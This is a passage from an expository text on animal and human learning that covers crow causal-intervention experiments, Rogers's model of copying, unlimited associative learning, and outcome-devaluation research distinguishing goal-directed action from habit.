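There is some evidence of this kind for causal intervention. In *Of babies and birds*, Taylor, Cheke and colleagues (2014) tested New Caledonian crows, which make sophisticated tools in the wild, and children within two weeks of their second birthday. Both faced a clear plastic box with six holes. If a block fell through the correct hole, it landed on a platform, which turned and released a reward. The crows got meat, and the children got a marble to use in a marble run.

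In some trials the block began on a ledge inside the box with a reward attached. When the subject grabbed for this reward, it accidentally knocked the block onto the platform and got a second reward. In the other trials the block lay outside the box, and the subject had to pick it up and put it through the correct hole. No one had shown it this action, and it had never been rewarded for it. It could know what to do only if it had noticed what the falling block did.

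Five crows had 100 trials of each kind, and none ever put the block in the box. They did learn to push the block off the ledge, usually quite quickly. When it was outside the box, they touched it at first but ignored it by the end. Crows are physically able to insert the block, though. The researchers trained three other crows by rewarding them for each small step, and all three learned to lift the block and put it in the box, after about 112 trials on average.

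Of the 22 children, 16 solved the problem within the 20 trials allowed. One of them solved it before ever seeing the block fall, and the researchers left that child out of the analysis. The other 15 needed about six trials on average, three of each kind. The researchers analysed the behaviour of 14 successful children in detail. Five of them tried a wrong hole first, so they may have been using trial and error. The other nine put the block only in the correct hole, far more than chance would predict with six holes.

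This striking difference may not be due entirely to causal reasoning. An adult encouraged the children to get the ball, though without telling them how. Two-year-olds have also had a lot of practice putting blocks into holes, which may be why one of them needed no demonstration. The sample of five crows was small, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge.

Jacobs, von Bayern and colleagues (2015) argued in *Corvids create novel causal interventions after all* that the conclusion was premature on grounds of both method and theory. In an earlier experiment by von Bayern and others, crows that had pushed down a platform with their beaks later dropped a stone on it when it was out of reach. Taylor and colleagues replied that those crows had felt themselves move the platform, whereas a true intervention has to come from observation alone. By that standard, the crows did not make a true intervention,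 but they still found a new way to produce an effect.

Crows also seem to know something about causes. In *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types*, Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues (2011) trained crows to drop objects into a tube of water to raise floating food. The crows learned to choose objects that worked, but not which objects brought food when the connection was arbitrary. Association alone should have let them learn both. "Causal understanding" probably covers several abilities, so it would be awkward to treat as a single stage.

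### How low is the bar for Popperian creatures?

Godfrey-Smith sees a natural path from the Pearlian creature to the Popperian one. An animal that can work out what would happen if it shook a branch can use that ability to compare actions before trying any of them. By this standard, people are Popperian creatures. Some other mammals and some birds might be, but he doesn't think it is completely clear that any are.

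Dennett's list is far longer, because he sometimes requires only that an animal use information about its surroundings to filter what it tries. Godfrey-Smith objects that classical conditioning can do this. If an animal has learned that a certain smell predicts a predator, it may freeze when it notices the smell and so never try walking toward it. Experience has filtered its behaviour, but the animal hasn't considered an option or assessed where it would lead. If that makes it Popperian, all Humean creatures could be Popperian. The third floor of Dennett's tower would then include animals that can't learn from rewards, which the second floor requires.

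The charge seems right, and it also causes trouble for Dennett's later attempt to fill the gap between Skinnerian and Popperian creatures. His main example was the rat that avoids a food after being sick. A nematode does something similar, and Godfrey-Smith thinks it may do so by classical conditioning. If the rat does too, Dennett's example involves a kind of learning that belongs below the Skinnerian stage, not between the two. Dennett could keep using the word broadly, but then the Popperian stage would no longer be a form of generate-and-test, which requires a test of consequences and not just a filter.

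On the stricter definition, crows may again be the best candidates. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, three of four birds chose different tools depending on which apparatus they had seen someone set up for later. In *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows*, four of eight birds made a tool long enough to reach food by joining pieces that were each too short, without any training in how to combine them. The researchers suggest the birds may have simulated the result, but say the underlying process remains unclear. If crows do test plans internally, and can't turn an observed cause into an intervention, then a creature can become Popperian without first being Pearlian.

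### Does copying make a population better off?

In 1989 the anthropologist Alan Rogers published a model in which copying spreads because copiers get the answer without having to search for it, yet the population ends up no better off. In the model, the right behaviour adds *b* to an individual's fitness, and learning it by trial and error subtracts *c*. Between generations, the environment changes with probability *u*, which makes all the old behaviour useless. Learners always find the right behaviour, so they get *b* − *c*. Copiers avoid this loss, and each imitates a random member of the previous generation.

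Let *b* be 10, *c* be 4 and *u* be 0.2. If everyone learns, everyone gets 6. A lone copier imitates someone who had the right behaviour, which is still right 80% of the time, so the copier gets 8 on average. In general, the first copiers get an average of (1 − *u*)*b*. This is more than the learners' *b* − *c* whenever *c* is greater than *ub*, that is, whenever learning reduces a learner's payoff by more than a copier can expect to lose by being out of date. Copiers then become more common.

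As they do, they increasingly copy one another, and nobody may have checked the behaviour for generations. Let *p* be the share of copiers and *s* the average chance that a copier gets it right. A copier is right if the environment hasn't changed and the individual it copied was right. That individual was either a learner, who was certainly right, or another copier, who was right with probability *s*. So:

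*s* = (1 − *u*)[(1 − *p*) + *ps*]

Solving for *s* gives:

*s* = (1 − *u*)(1 − *p*) / [1 − (1 − *u*)*p*]

When copiers are rare, *s* is close to 1 − *u*, and it falls toward zero as their share approaches 100%. Learners could therefore easily invade a population made up only of copiers. The proportions stabilize when copiers and learners do equally well, at *bs* = *b* − *c*. In the example, *s* is then 0.6 and 62.5% of the population are copiers.

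But the learners still get *b* − *c*, as they did before there were any copiers, and the copiers now get the same, so average fitness is still 6.

This depends on the copying being blind. Suppose instead that everyone copies first, can tell without losing fitness whether the behaviour works, and learns by trial and error only if it doesn't. Everyone then ends up with the right behaviour and loses fitness to learning only in the 20% of generations in which the environment has changed. Average fitness rises to 9.2. Godfrey-Smith also notes that more selective imitation, such as copying only what seems to succeed, can have enormous evolutionary consequences.

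The model also shows that one ability can depend on another without the two being nested. Rogers's copiers need someone in the population to learn by trial and error, but they never have to do it themselves. All real copiers may also be able to learn from rewards, but copying doesn't logically require it.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes doubts that imitation is a separate kind of learning. She argues that in many cases, at least, social learning consists of ordinary associative processes at work in a social setting. A tortoise that sees another tortoise walk around one end of a fence and reach food may come to associate that end with food and go there, just as it might if it had seen food there with no other tortoise present. Heyes accepts that some animals pay special attention to what others do, but this changes what goes into the learning process, not the process itself. Reports of imitation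 in fairly solitary animals support her, because tortoises would have benefited little from evolving special equipment for learning from each other. If she is right, Godfrey-Smith's mimetic creature is mostly a Skinnerian or Humean creature that pays attention to others, and he concedes that the separate category would then be a bit misleading.

### Unlimited associative learning

Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg also think that association can go a long way, but they see a major transition within it. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, call the more advanced form "unlimited associative learning". An animal that has it can do four things:

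- It can learn about new combinations of features, such as the colour, shape and smell of a particular apple, and treat each combination as a single thing.
- It can learn that the same thing is good in one situation and bad in another.
- It can learn that one event predicts another even when there is a gap between them.
- It can use what it has learned as a basis for learning something further, for example that a light predicts the bell that predicts food.

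"Unlimited" means that the range of things an animal could learn in this way is open-ended. Jablonka and Ginsburg date the first such animals to the Cambrian, the period of rapid animal evolution that began about 540 million years ago. They think the ability evolved two or three times, in vertebrates, in some arthropods and in cephalopods such as the octopus.

They also propose it as a marker of consciousness, meaning that any living animal that learns this way has the parts needed for basic subjective experience. That is a much bigger claim, and one could accept the stage without accepting it.

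Unlimited associative learning, Jablonka and Ginsburg's stage, doesn't match either side of Godfrey-Smith's distinction between Humean and Skinnerian creatures. He separates animals by whether they learn from correlations or from rewards, whereas Jablonka and Ginsburg care more about how rich the associations can be, whether they involve stimuli or actions. An anemone that learns to fear a light would not qualify. On present evidence, neither would a box jellyfish that learns to avoid stripes, even if this turns out to be true instrumental conditioning.

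Their proposal is also easier to refute than one that merely lists advanced abilities, because they argue that all four abilities depend on one connected system for perceiving, remembering, evaluating and acting. A species that could link events separated in time but couldn't learn about combinations wouldn't count as having unlimited associative learning. If many species had some of the four abilities without the others, the case for treating unlimited associative learning as a single step would be weaker.

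## How can an experiment tell goal-directed action from habit?

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food is a Skinnerian creature, but it could have learned either of two things. It may know that pressing brings food, and press because it wants some. Or past rewards may have strengthened a connection between the lever and the movement, so that seeing the lever is enough to make the rat press. Researchers on animal learning call the pressing a goal-directed action if it depends on the rat knowing what pressing brings about and currently wanting that outcome. They call it a habit if the lever triggers it however much or little the rat currently wants the food.

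Goal-directed action and habit look the same from the outside. A hungry rat will press the lever and eat the pellet in either case, just as a commuter may turn left towards the office every weekday whether or not they are thinking of it. The difference shows only when the commuter doesn't want to go to the office. Someone who makes the same turn on a Saturday, when they mean to go to the beach, is probably acting from habit. The outcome devaluation test puts a rat in a similar position.

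### Making the reward worthless

The experimenter first trains a rat to press a lever for a reward, such as sugar pellets. Usually only some presses produce a pellet, because the rat must later keep pressing for a while without pellets during the test, and a rat used to getting one every time soon stops.

The experimenter then makes the pellets worthless to the rat while it has no access to the lever. One method is to let the rat eat some pellets and then inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill, so that it comes to dislike them. Another is to let it eat as many as it wants just before the test, often for an hour. Satiety wears off by the next day, but an aversion caused by illness can be permanent, so satiety makes it easier to test the same rat with and without devaluation. The lever is kept out of reach because a rat that fell ill just after pressing it might associate the illness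 with pressing and avoid the lever for that reason alone.

Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing no longer brings pellets. If it did, even a rat acting purely from habit would slow down, because pressing would bring a pellet that disgusted it, and that bad result would weaken the connection between the lever and the pressing, as the law of effect predicts. Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor explain in *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus-maze* that this can't happen without pellets, because the rat never experiences a press followed by a bad pellet. Devaluation can then reduce its pressing only if the rat combines two things it learned on separate occasions: that pressing brings pellets, and that pellets are no longer any good.

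All rats eventually stop pressing a lever that does nothing, and a rat that has been ill or has a full stomach may be less active anyway. So the experimenter has to compare any decline in pressing with the decline in rats that got just as ill, or just as full, on some other food.

It also helps to check that the reward has lost its value. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that incomplete devaluation can lead researchers to mistake people's goal-directed actions for habits. For example, someone who still likes crisps after eating a bowl of them has a reason to keep working for more.

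### Adams and Dickinson's rats

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) gave hungry rats two kinds of food. The rats had to press a lever for one kind, and the other came whatever they did. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in another. The researchers then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats next had the lever, with no food, the first group pressed less than the control group in both experiments.

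The control group makes this result hard to explain in other ways. Rats in both groups had pressed for one food, eaten another for free, and come to dislike one of the two. Later tests confirmed that the aversions were about equally strong. The only important difference was whether the food a rat now disliked was the one it had pressed for. This difference could affect its pressing only if the rat had learned which food pressing brought. Thorndike's law does not require such knowledge, because a reward can strengthen a connection without the animal remembering what the reward was. *A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019) describes the result as exactly what we should expect if the rats pressed because they knew that pressing caused the food to arrive.

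The rats that had come to dislike the pellets they earned still pressed a little, and Adams and Dickinson suspected that these remaining presses were habits. In 1982 Adams reported that the amount of training also mattered. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less once the pellets lost their value, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing much as before. If this is right, a rat starts with the more sophisticated kind of control and shifts to the simpler kind with practice, which is the opposite of moving up a hierarchy. Later attempts to create habits through extra training have had mixed results.

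*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a version with two actions that many researchers now use. A rat learns to press a lever for one reward, such as food pellets, and to pull a chain for another, such as sugar water. The experimenter then devalues one reward and lets the rat choose between the lever and the chain. Tiredness or a general loss of appetite should reduce both actions, so if the rat avoids only the action whose reward it no longer wants, it probably knows which action brings which reward. A drawback for studying habits is that they don't emerge when animals train on more than one such pairing of action and reward, according to Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*.

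The test also works on behaviour other than pressing levers. Kosaki and colleagues trained rats in a T-shaped maze that always had chocolate-flavoured pellets at the end of the same arm. A rat could find them by heading for that place or by making the same turn every time. The researchers then started the rats from the opposite side, so that the usual turn led away from where the pellets had been. After an hour of eating their ordinary food, 14 of 24 rats went to the old place and 10 made the usual turn. After an hour of eating chocolate pellets, 6 of the same rats went to the old place and 18 made the usual turn.

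Heading for a place seems to depend on wanting what is there, but turning left doesn't seem to. Rats that have merely had enough of a food probably don't go out of their way to avoid it, though a rat that did would also have ended up in the arm that the usual turn led to. In a second experiment, rats with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for finding places, mostly made the usual turn whether or not they were full of pellets, as we would expect if the turn was a habit.

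### Testing whether the animal knows its action matters

A rat might connect pressing with pellets without knowing that its pressing makes any difference to whether pellets arrive. To check, researchers use a companion test called contingency degradation, in which they go on rewarding the action but also give the reward away. One simple measure of the contingency is how much more likely food is with a press than without one:

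Δ*P* = *P*(food | press) − *P*(food | no press)

Suppose a press brings a pellet 5% of the time, and the rat never gets one in a second without a press. Then Δ*P*, the difference between the two probabilities, is 0.05. Now the experimenter adds a 5% chance of a free pellet in every second in which the rat doesn't press. A press still brings a pellet as often as before, but Δ*P* is zero because the rat is just as likely to get one without pressing. If the rat keeps track of what its pressing achieves, it should press less.

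Free food could also reduce pressing by filling the rat up or keeping it busy eating, so this test needs a comparison as well. *Controlling one's world* describes a version in which marmosets learned two actions that each earned a different juice. The researchers gave the monkeys free juice, which was either the juice they were working for or a different one. The monkeys worked less when it was the same juice. They had free juice to drink in both cases, so drinking it can't fully explain the difference, although they might also have been tiring of that flavour.

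An animal can apparently pass one of the tests without passing the other. *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* describes an experiment that used a drug to try to disrupt rats' memory of pressing a lever for a reward. The treated rats still responded to a change in the reward's value, but they seemed worse at adjusting when the link between pressing and reward changed. This may be because classical conditioning was driving what remained of their behaviour. Rats also poke their noses into the food tray less often when the food has lost its value, and this can be a classically conditioned response. So sensitivity to devaluation may not be enough to show that an animal knows what its action does.

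### Beliefs and desires

Dickinson and his colleagues count an action as goal-directed only if the animal believes, in some sense, that the action brings about the outcome, and desires that outcome. Experimenters can test the belief by changing the contingency between action and outcome, and the desire by changing the value of the reward. *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making* (Shea, Krug and Tobler, 2008) cites a later version of these criteria, by Dickinson and Balleine, that also requires the animal to represent the outcome while it is acting.

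In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson used these criteria to argue about when an animal's action is intentional. They used the word in its philosophical sense, in which beliefs and desires are intentional because they are about something. They held that we shouldn't explain an action by beliefs and desires without experimental evidence that it results from a belief and a desire that together make it rational. A rat's lever pressing would qualify if it passed both tests.

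Some behaviour looks purposeful but isn't guided by its consequences. If a small visual stimulus regularly signals food, a pigeon will approach and peck it. Suppose the experimenter now cancels the food whenever the pigeon pecks. After a while the pigeon stops, because the stimulus no longer signals food. Food then follows the stimulus again, and soon the pigeon is pecking and losing its food. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, show one pigeon going through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and say that the cycle can often continue indefinitely.

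Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff suggested that animals in such experiments might still get food often enough to go on believing that approaching it works. Chicks in one experiment kept approaching a food bowl although this succeeded only about 30% of the time. Heyes and Dickinson reply that this suggestion can't explain why the pigeon goes back to pecking after a run of trials in which it got food by not pecking. If the pigeon were acting on a belief about how to get food, it should have learned from those trials not to peck. That seems a convincing reason to deny that the pecking is intentional, though some of the pigeon's other behavior might be.

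Allen and Bekoff also objected that no single experiment can refute a claim about an animal's beliefs, because we can always save the claim by changing some other assumption. Heyes and Dickinson agree, and accept that an animal might fail their tests because the experimenter had changed the wrong thing. But they think researchers must be willing to give up such explanations at some point. Otherwise nothing would stop us from attributing beliefs to a sunflower that turns toward the light.

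A third disagreement concerns mental states that don't show up in rational action. Allen and Bekoff thought that a bee's cognitive map might be about the bee's surroundings even if the bee's behaviour failed the tests. Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could know this unless the bee acted in ways that made sense given what the map represented. Natural selection can make a mindless response look sensible in an animal's normal environment, so useful behaviour isn't enough evidence. The difference between mindless and rational behaviour shows only when the environment changes, as it did when Wilsson's beavers heard the sound of running water from a loudspeaker.

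"Belief" may still seem too strong a word for what a rat has, because its knowledge that pressing brings pellets may not contain separate ideas of pressing and of pellets that it could recombine into other thoughts. Shea and colleagues describe a restaurant where diners order by number. If the waiter writes "142", the chef makes Sichuan beef with rice, although no part of the number stands for beef or for rice. The rat's knowledge could likewise guide its choices well without having separate parts. A rat that pressed less after devaluation could have either kind of knowledge.

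### Rats that have to taste the food again

A rat that has been ill after eating something often doesn't stop working for it straight away. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water in a single session and then received an injection that made them ill. When the rats were later tested without reward, they pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar water again since their illness.

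Balleine and Dickinson favour a two-step explanation. First, the illness links the taste of sugar water to nausea. Then, when the rat next drinks some, it finds the taste disgusting and learns that it has gone off sugar water. The aversion affects whether the rat will work for more only after this second step, which they call incentive learning. Similarly, a person who gets food poisoning after a curry might not discover that they've gone off it until they order it again a month later and find the first mouthful revolting. The rats in the 1981 experiments had several rounds of food and illness, so they had plenty of chances to discover their aversion.

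Rats may also need to learn how changes in their own needs affect what a food is worth. Sugar water relieves thirst and dry pellets don't, but Heyes and Dickinson report that a rat that goes from hungry to thirsty changes what it works for only if it has already consumed both while thirsty.

These findings complicate Dennett's suggestion that a possible action can come to have a bad smell. His example was a rat that avoids a food after being sick. But turning away from food is different from no longer working to get it, and the bad feeling may not affect the rat's lever pressing until the rat has tasted the food again.

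Robert Rescorla, however, found that re-tasting wasn't always necessary. In experiments published in 1992 and 1994, he trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for pellets and the other for sugar water. He made them ill once after they had consumed one of the two foods, then let them choose between the lever and the chain, with neither rewarded. The rats did less of the action that had earned that food, even though they hadn't tasted it since becoming ill.

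A small difference in equipment may explain the conflict. In Balleine and Dickinson's boxes, a rat that had pressed the lever still had to push open a panel to reach its reward. After a single illness, rats pushed the panel less even if they hadn't tasted the reward again, but they pressed the lever as much as before. Rescorla's boxes had no panel, so the lever or chain was the last thing a rat handled before the food. Perhaps illness directly suppresses actions close to the food, and affects earlier ones only through incentive learning.

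To test this, Balleine and colleagues removed the need to push a panel and trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order. Half had to press a lever and then pull a chain, and the other half did the reverse. Eight rats got the injection immediately after one session with sugar water as the reward. The other eight got it six hours later, too late for the illness to put them off sugar water. In the unrewarded test the next day, the two groups performed the first action about equally often, but the rats injected immediately performed the second less often. In a second experiment, all the rats got the injection right after the session, and half then tasted the sugar water again while the rest had plain water. Tasting the sugar water again reduced the first action but did not affect the second.

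The groups were small, but the results fit Balleine and colleagues' explanation well. They think classical conditioning affects actions close to the reward, while earlier actions depend on the value the animal has learned from experience. If so, an animal might pass a devaluation test because of classical conditioning alone, particularly if the experimenter measures the last thing it does before eating.

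### Why failing the test proves less

An animal can also fail the test for reasons other than habit. A rat that hasn't re-tasted its reward may keep pressing the lever even though it knows what the lever does. Watson and colleagues point out that researchers usually infer habit when they find no difference between responses for devalued and valued rewards, but that this result could have several causes. The rat may be confused, may not have learned the task yet, or may have noticed that rewards have stopped and be trying things out. Researchers may also miss a real difference if the experiment is small.

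The length of the test and the method of devaluation can both affect the result. Rats whose food has been devalued often differ most from other rats in the first few minutes. Both groups then slow down as pressing the lever keeps producing nothing, so a researcher who counts presses over a longer period may find no difference. Watson and colleagues suggest that devaluing the food by feeding a rat just before the test may change its situation enough to shift it from habit back to goal-directed control. Researchers who study habits therefore generally devalue the food by pairing it with illness instead.

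### Two circuits in the brain

The strongest evidence that habit is more than a failure to pass the devaluation test comes from rats with brain damage. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, found that damage to the dorsolateral striatum made rats pass a devaluation test that healthy rats failed. If insensitivity to devaluation were only confusion or poor learning, we would expect brain damage to make it more common.

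Yin and colleagues damaged the outer part of the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain, in some rats and gave others a sham operation. They then trained both groups to press a lever for sugar on a schedule that tends to produce habits, in which a press is rewarded only after some time has passed. Next they gave some rats in each group an aversion to the sugar, and these rats ate less of it whether or not they had brain damage. When tested with no sugar available, the healthy rats with the aversion kept pressing, while the brain-damaged rats with the aversion pressed less. In a second experiment, which also included rats with damage to the inner part of the dorsal striatum, only damage to the outer part had this effect.

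Conversely, according to Watson and colleagues, rats whose inner dorsal striatum isn't working act out of habit where they would otherwise be goal-directed. The prefrontal cortex, toward the front of the brain, has a similar division. When healthy rats have earned about 500 rewards from one lever and 50 from another, devaluation reduces their pressing only on the less familiar lever. It reduces pressing on neither lever in rats with damage to the prelimbic region, and on both in rats with damage to the neighbouring infralimbic region.

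However, the brain areas don't correspond perfectly to the two criteria for goal-directed action. Coutureau, Esclassan and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes*, found that rats could adjust to changes in contingency without the medial prefrontal cortex, the larger area that contains both regions. Knowing that an action works and responding to the current value of its outcome may depend on partly different circuits.

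The experiment by Yin and colleagues also bears on whether habit and goal-directed action are nested stages. Their rats were damaged before they learned to press the lever, but they still learned to press it for the sake of the sugar. A rat evidently doesn't need to be able to form this sort of habit to act for a goal, so goal-directed action doesn't seem to depend on habit in principle. The damaged rats may have kept other habits, and evolution could still have produced habit first. But if every healthy rat has both, that may only be because of how rats happened to evolve.

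## Does practice turn goal-directed actions into habits?

Practice can turn a goal-directed action into a habit, but not always, and in rats the change is fairly easy to reverse. Textbooks often give a simpler account, in which an animal first presses a lever because it wants the food, and after enough repetitions the lever itself triggers the pressing. The rats that Adams trained in 1982 fit this account, because those with more training kept pressing after the food was devalued. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports that about 360 rewarded presses were enough to create a habit in some of his laboratory's experiments.

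### Ratio and interval schedules

One explanation, the law of effect, is that each reward strengthens the connection between the lever and the press. Another, proposed by Anthony Dickinson, is that an action stays goal-directed as long as the animal experiences a correlation between how fast it responds and how often the reward comes.

This correlation depends on the schedule of rewards. On a ratio schedule, food depends on the number of presses. If each press has a 1 in 20 chance of producing a pellet, a rat that presses 20 times a minute gets one pellet a minute on average, and a rat that presses 40 times gets two. On an interval schedule, a pellet becomes available after some time has passed, and the next press collects it. Suppose the wait averages 60 seconds. A rat that presses at random moments, 20 times a minute on average, takes another 3 seconds to collect each pellet, so it gets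 one every 63 seconds. If it presses twice as fast, it gets one every 61.5 seconds, which is only 2.4% more food.

Dickinson and his colleagues reported in 1983 that rats became insensitive to devaluation more readily on interval schedules, as this account predicts. The account also suggests why practice might matter. A new rat presses at an uneven pace, so it can learn that more pressing brings more food. A well-trained rat presses at a steady pace and no longer experiences much variation. A rat that switches between two levers still experiences it, which may be why habits rarely form when animals have a choice.

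*A Theory of Actions and Habits* formalizes this account. In it, the correlation sets the strength of goal-directed control, and rewards that closely follow an action build a separate habit strength. The rat's rate of pressing depends on the sum of the two. Bouton points out that surprisingly few experiments have tested whether a weakening correlation causes habits to form during long practice.

### Rats that practised and stayed goal-directed

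Bouton and his colleagues trained rats to press a lever for pellets, which they could earn only during a 30-second tone. Some rats had 66 sessions and earned about 1,054 pellets, roughly three times the number that had been enough to create a habit without a tone. These rats still pressed less when the pellets lost their value.

The likely reason is that about half the tones ended without a pellet, so the rats could never be sure of one. When the researchers arranged for every tone to bring at least one pellet, the rats formed a habit. Other rats earned just as many pellets, but in only half of the tones, and stayed goal-directed. Bouton thinks that animals stop paying attention to an action once its result no longer surprises them, and that the action then becomes a habit.

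Dickinson's account doesn't easily explain this result. Both groups got food for pressing during the tone and none for pressing at other times, so in both groups the rate of reward should have risen and fallen with the rate of pressing. Yet only one group formed a habit. Predictability doesn't fully explain habit formation either. When the signal was the lever sliding into the box, rats formed habits even if only half of the insertions led to food. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* describes a similar procedure in which rats were goal-directed after one session but became insensitive to devaluation within a few more.

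The evidence on ratio schedules is mixed. *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (2021) tested whether goal-directed control grows stronger with practice, the opposite of the textbook claim, and reports that it was at least maintained. Having two levers doesn't always prevent habits. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025), rats worked on two levers in turn for different rewards. They stayed sensitive to devaluation when a reward became available every 90 seconds on average, but not when one became available every 15 seconds. The rats on the 15-second schedule had also received more rewards in total, which may have contributed to the difference.

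### Attempts to create habits in people

In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues seemed to show the textbook pattern in people. Sixteen participants pressed keys for snacks in a brain scanner for one day, and 15 did so for three days. Each participant then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer appealing. Afterwards the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group kept pressing.

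De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, then reported five failed attempts to create habits through extra training. The last two closely followed Tricomi's procedure, but without the scanner.

| What people worked for | People | Less training | More training | What changed before the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding an electric shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | Shocks to one wrist disconnected |
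| Avoiding an unpleasant noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | One earpiece removed |
| Pictures of coins worth points | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal | Some coins now cost points |
| Chocolate or corn chips | 64 | 1 day, about 1,900 presses | 3 days, about 8,600 presses | Participants ate their fill of one snack |
| Chocolate or popcorn | 51 | 1 day, about 2,100 presses | 3 days, about 11,400 presses | Participants ate their fill of one snack |

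In all five experiments, people cut back on the response that had become pointless. In the shock experiment, for example, correct responses fell by 74 percentage points for the disconnected wrist and by 2 for the other wrist. Extra training made no reliable difference. In each of the last three experiments, the data were about four times as likely if extra training had no effect on sensitivity to devaluation as if it had one. The results were less clear in the noise experiment, where people with 48 trials per signal seemed less sensitive than those with 4, but people with 96 did not.

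Three days of training may be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which new everyday habits took 66 days to form on average, with a range of 18 to 254. Later laboratory experiments have also mostly failed to produce habits through longer training. Two further attempts to repeat Tricomi's result, one at several sites and one in a scanner, found no effect of training length. In October 2025, *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reported three preregistered experiments in which pressing a key began to make a reward less likely, while the reward's value stayed the same. People with three days of extra practice cut back on pressing just as much as people with less.

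Vázquez-Millán and colleagues tried again in 2026 with 107 people, replacing the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that were worth money. After one or three days of training, participants read a message saying that one of the two would now lose them money. Three days of training produced no more habit than one. If anything, it produced less, because 40 of the 52 people who trained for three days clearly adjusted their pressing, compared with 31 of the 55 who trained for one.

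At least one study has succeeded in showing that habits increase with the length of training. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes this 2023 study, which trained people through a game on their phones during everyday life. But the most engaged players, who got more practice and more rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed, which repetition alone can't explain.

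### Other reasons for failing a devaluation test

Researchers usually infer habit from a failed devaluation test, so they can mistake weak goal-directed control for a strong habit. De Wit and colleagues give the example of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, whose errors on one such test were related to how well they knew which action earned which outcome, but not to how well they knew which action went with which signal. This pattern looks more like a gap in knowledge than an unusually strong habit.

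Iguchi, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found a similar problem in rats that had barely begun training. Their rats ignored devaluation after 2 or 8 sessions, responded to it after 16, and ignored it again after 31. The devaluation test alone would class both the early and late behavior as habit, but the rats with 2 sessions were probably still exploring. When the researchers offered a second, unfamiliar lever, those rats pressed both levers without a clear preference, while the rats with 31 sessions pressed almost only the familiar one. The rats in this study learned slowly, and other experiments have found goal-directed action much earlier.

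Forgetting can also look like habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues excluded 16 people who couldn't say which picture went with which reward, because someone who doesn't know this can't tell which key to avoid when a reward loses its value.

Weak devaluation may explain some of the human results. In the two later attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment, most people in both groups kept pressing for the snack they had just eaten. The researchers suggested that a single day had been enough to form a habit, so further practice made little difference. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think many of these people were still pursuing the snack on purpose, perhaps to eat later. They reanalysed the data and found that people whose liking for the snack had fallen less also tended to change their pressing less. The correlations were only about 0.2 and 0.28, so weak devaluation is unlikely to be the only cause.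 The one-day explanation also has a problem, because a habit formed in one day should still get stronger over three.

Direct evidence of a habit would be better, such as a practised response that people make even when they are trying to do something else. Experiments have found this by limiting people's time. People make the old response when rushed and the correct one when they have longer to prepare. But this result depends on the task. *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, published in August 2026, found that time pressure had different effects when a reward lost its value and when people had to learn new responses to old signals. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) had 60 people make goal-directed choices that sometimes matched a practised sequence and sometimes conflicted with it. This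 let them measure goal-directed and habitual control at once, without inferring one from the absence of the other.

### Skill without habit

A practised action can become fast and effortless without becoming a habit in the animal-learning sense. A fluent typist doesn't choose each finger movement, but the typing still depends on what the typist wants. They will stop typing a letter if they hear that its recipient is about to arrive.

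Some of de Wit and colleagues' participants seem to have been in this position. In the popcorn experiment, those with three days of practice agreed more strongly that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to", but they were just as ready to stop pressing for a snack they no longer wanted. Rats can also practise a skill without forming a habit. In *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum*, rats learned a skilled sequence of actions and then practised it twice a day for ten days, but the sequence remained sensitive to devaluation.

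The two may still be connected. In *Habits as action sequences*, Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014) argue that practice joins separate actions into chunks, which an animal then chooses as wholes. A rat in a box with one lever presses it, goes to the food tray, and presses again. After enough practice, "go to the tray, then press" may run as a single unit. Because the food pellet comes in the middle of this unit, the rat can keep valuing the sequence as before even after the pellet has become disgusting. If the rat sometimes has to press a different lever next, no fixed sequence forms and the rat stays goal-directed.

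They tested for chunks in 15 people, who made two choices in a row on each of 270 trials. The first choice usually led to a particular slot machine but sometimes to another, and the second choice was which arm to pull. After a win, people who repeated their first choice tended to pull the same arm again, even when they had landed at the other machine and had no reason to prefer that arm. They seem to have made both choices at once. This is good evidence that people form chunks, but only indirect evidence that chunks explain why a rat ignores devaluation.

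Brain evidence for habits may partly reflect how much an action has been practised. Bouton describes an experiment in which switching off rats' infralimbic cortex, a region thought to support habits, reduced a heavily practised action but not a newer one. Devaluation tests showed that both actions were still goal-directed, so the region may matter for well-practised behaviour, whether habitual or goal-directed.

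### How habits turn back

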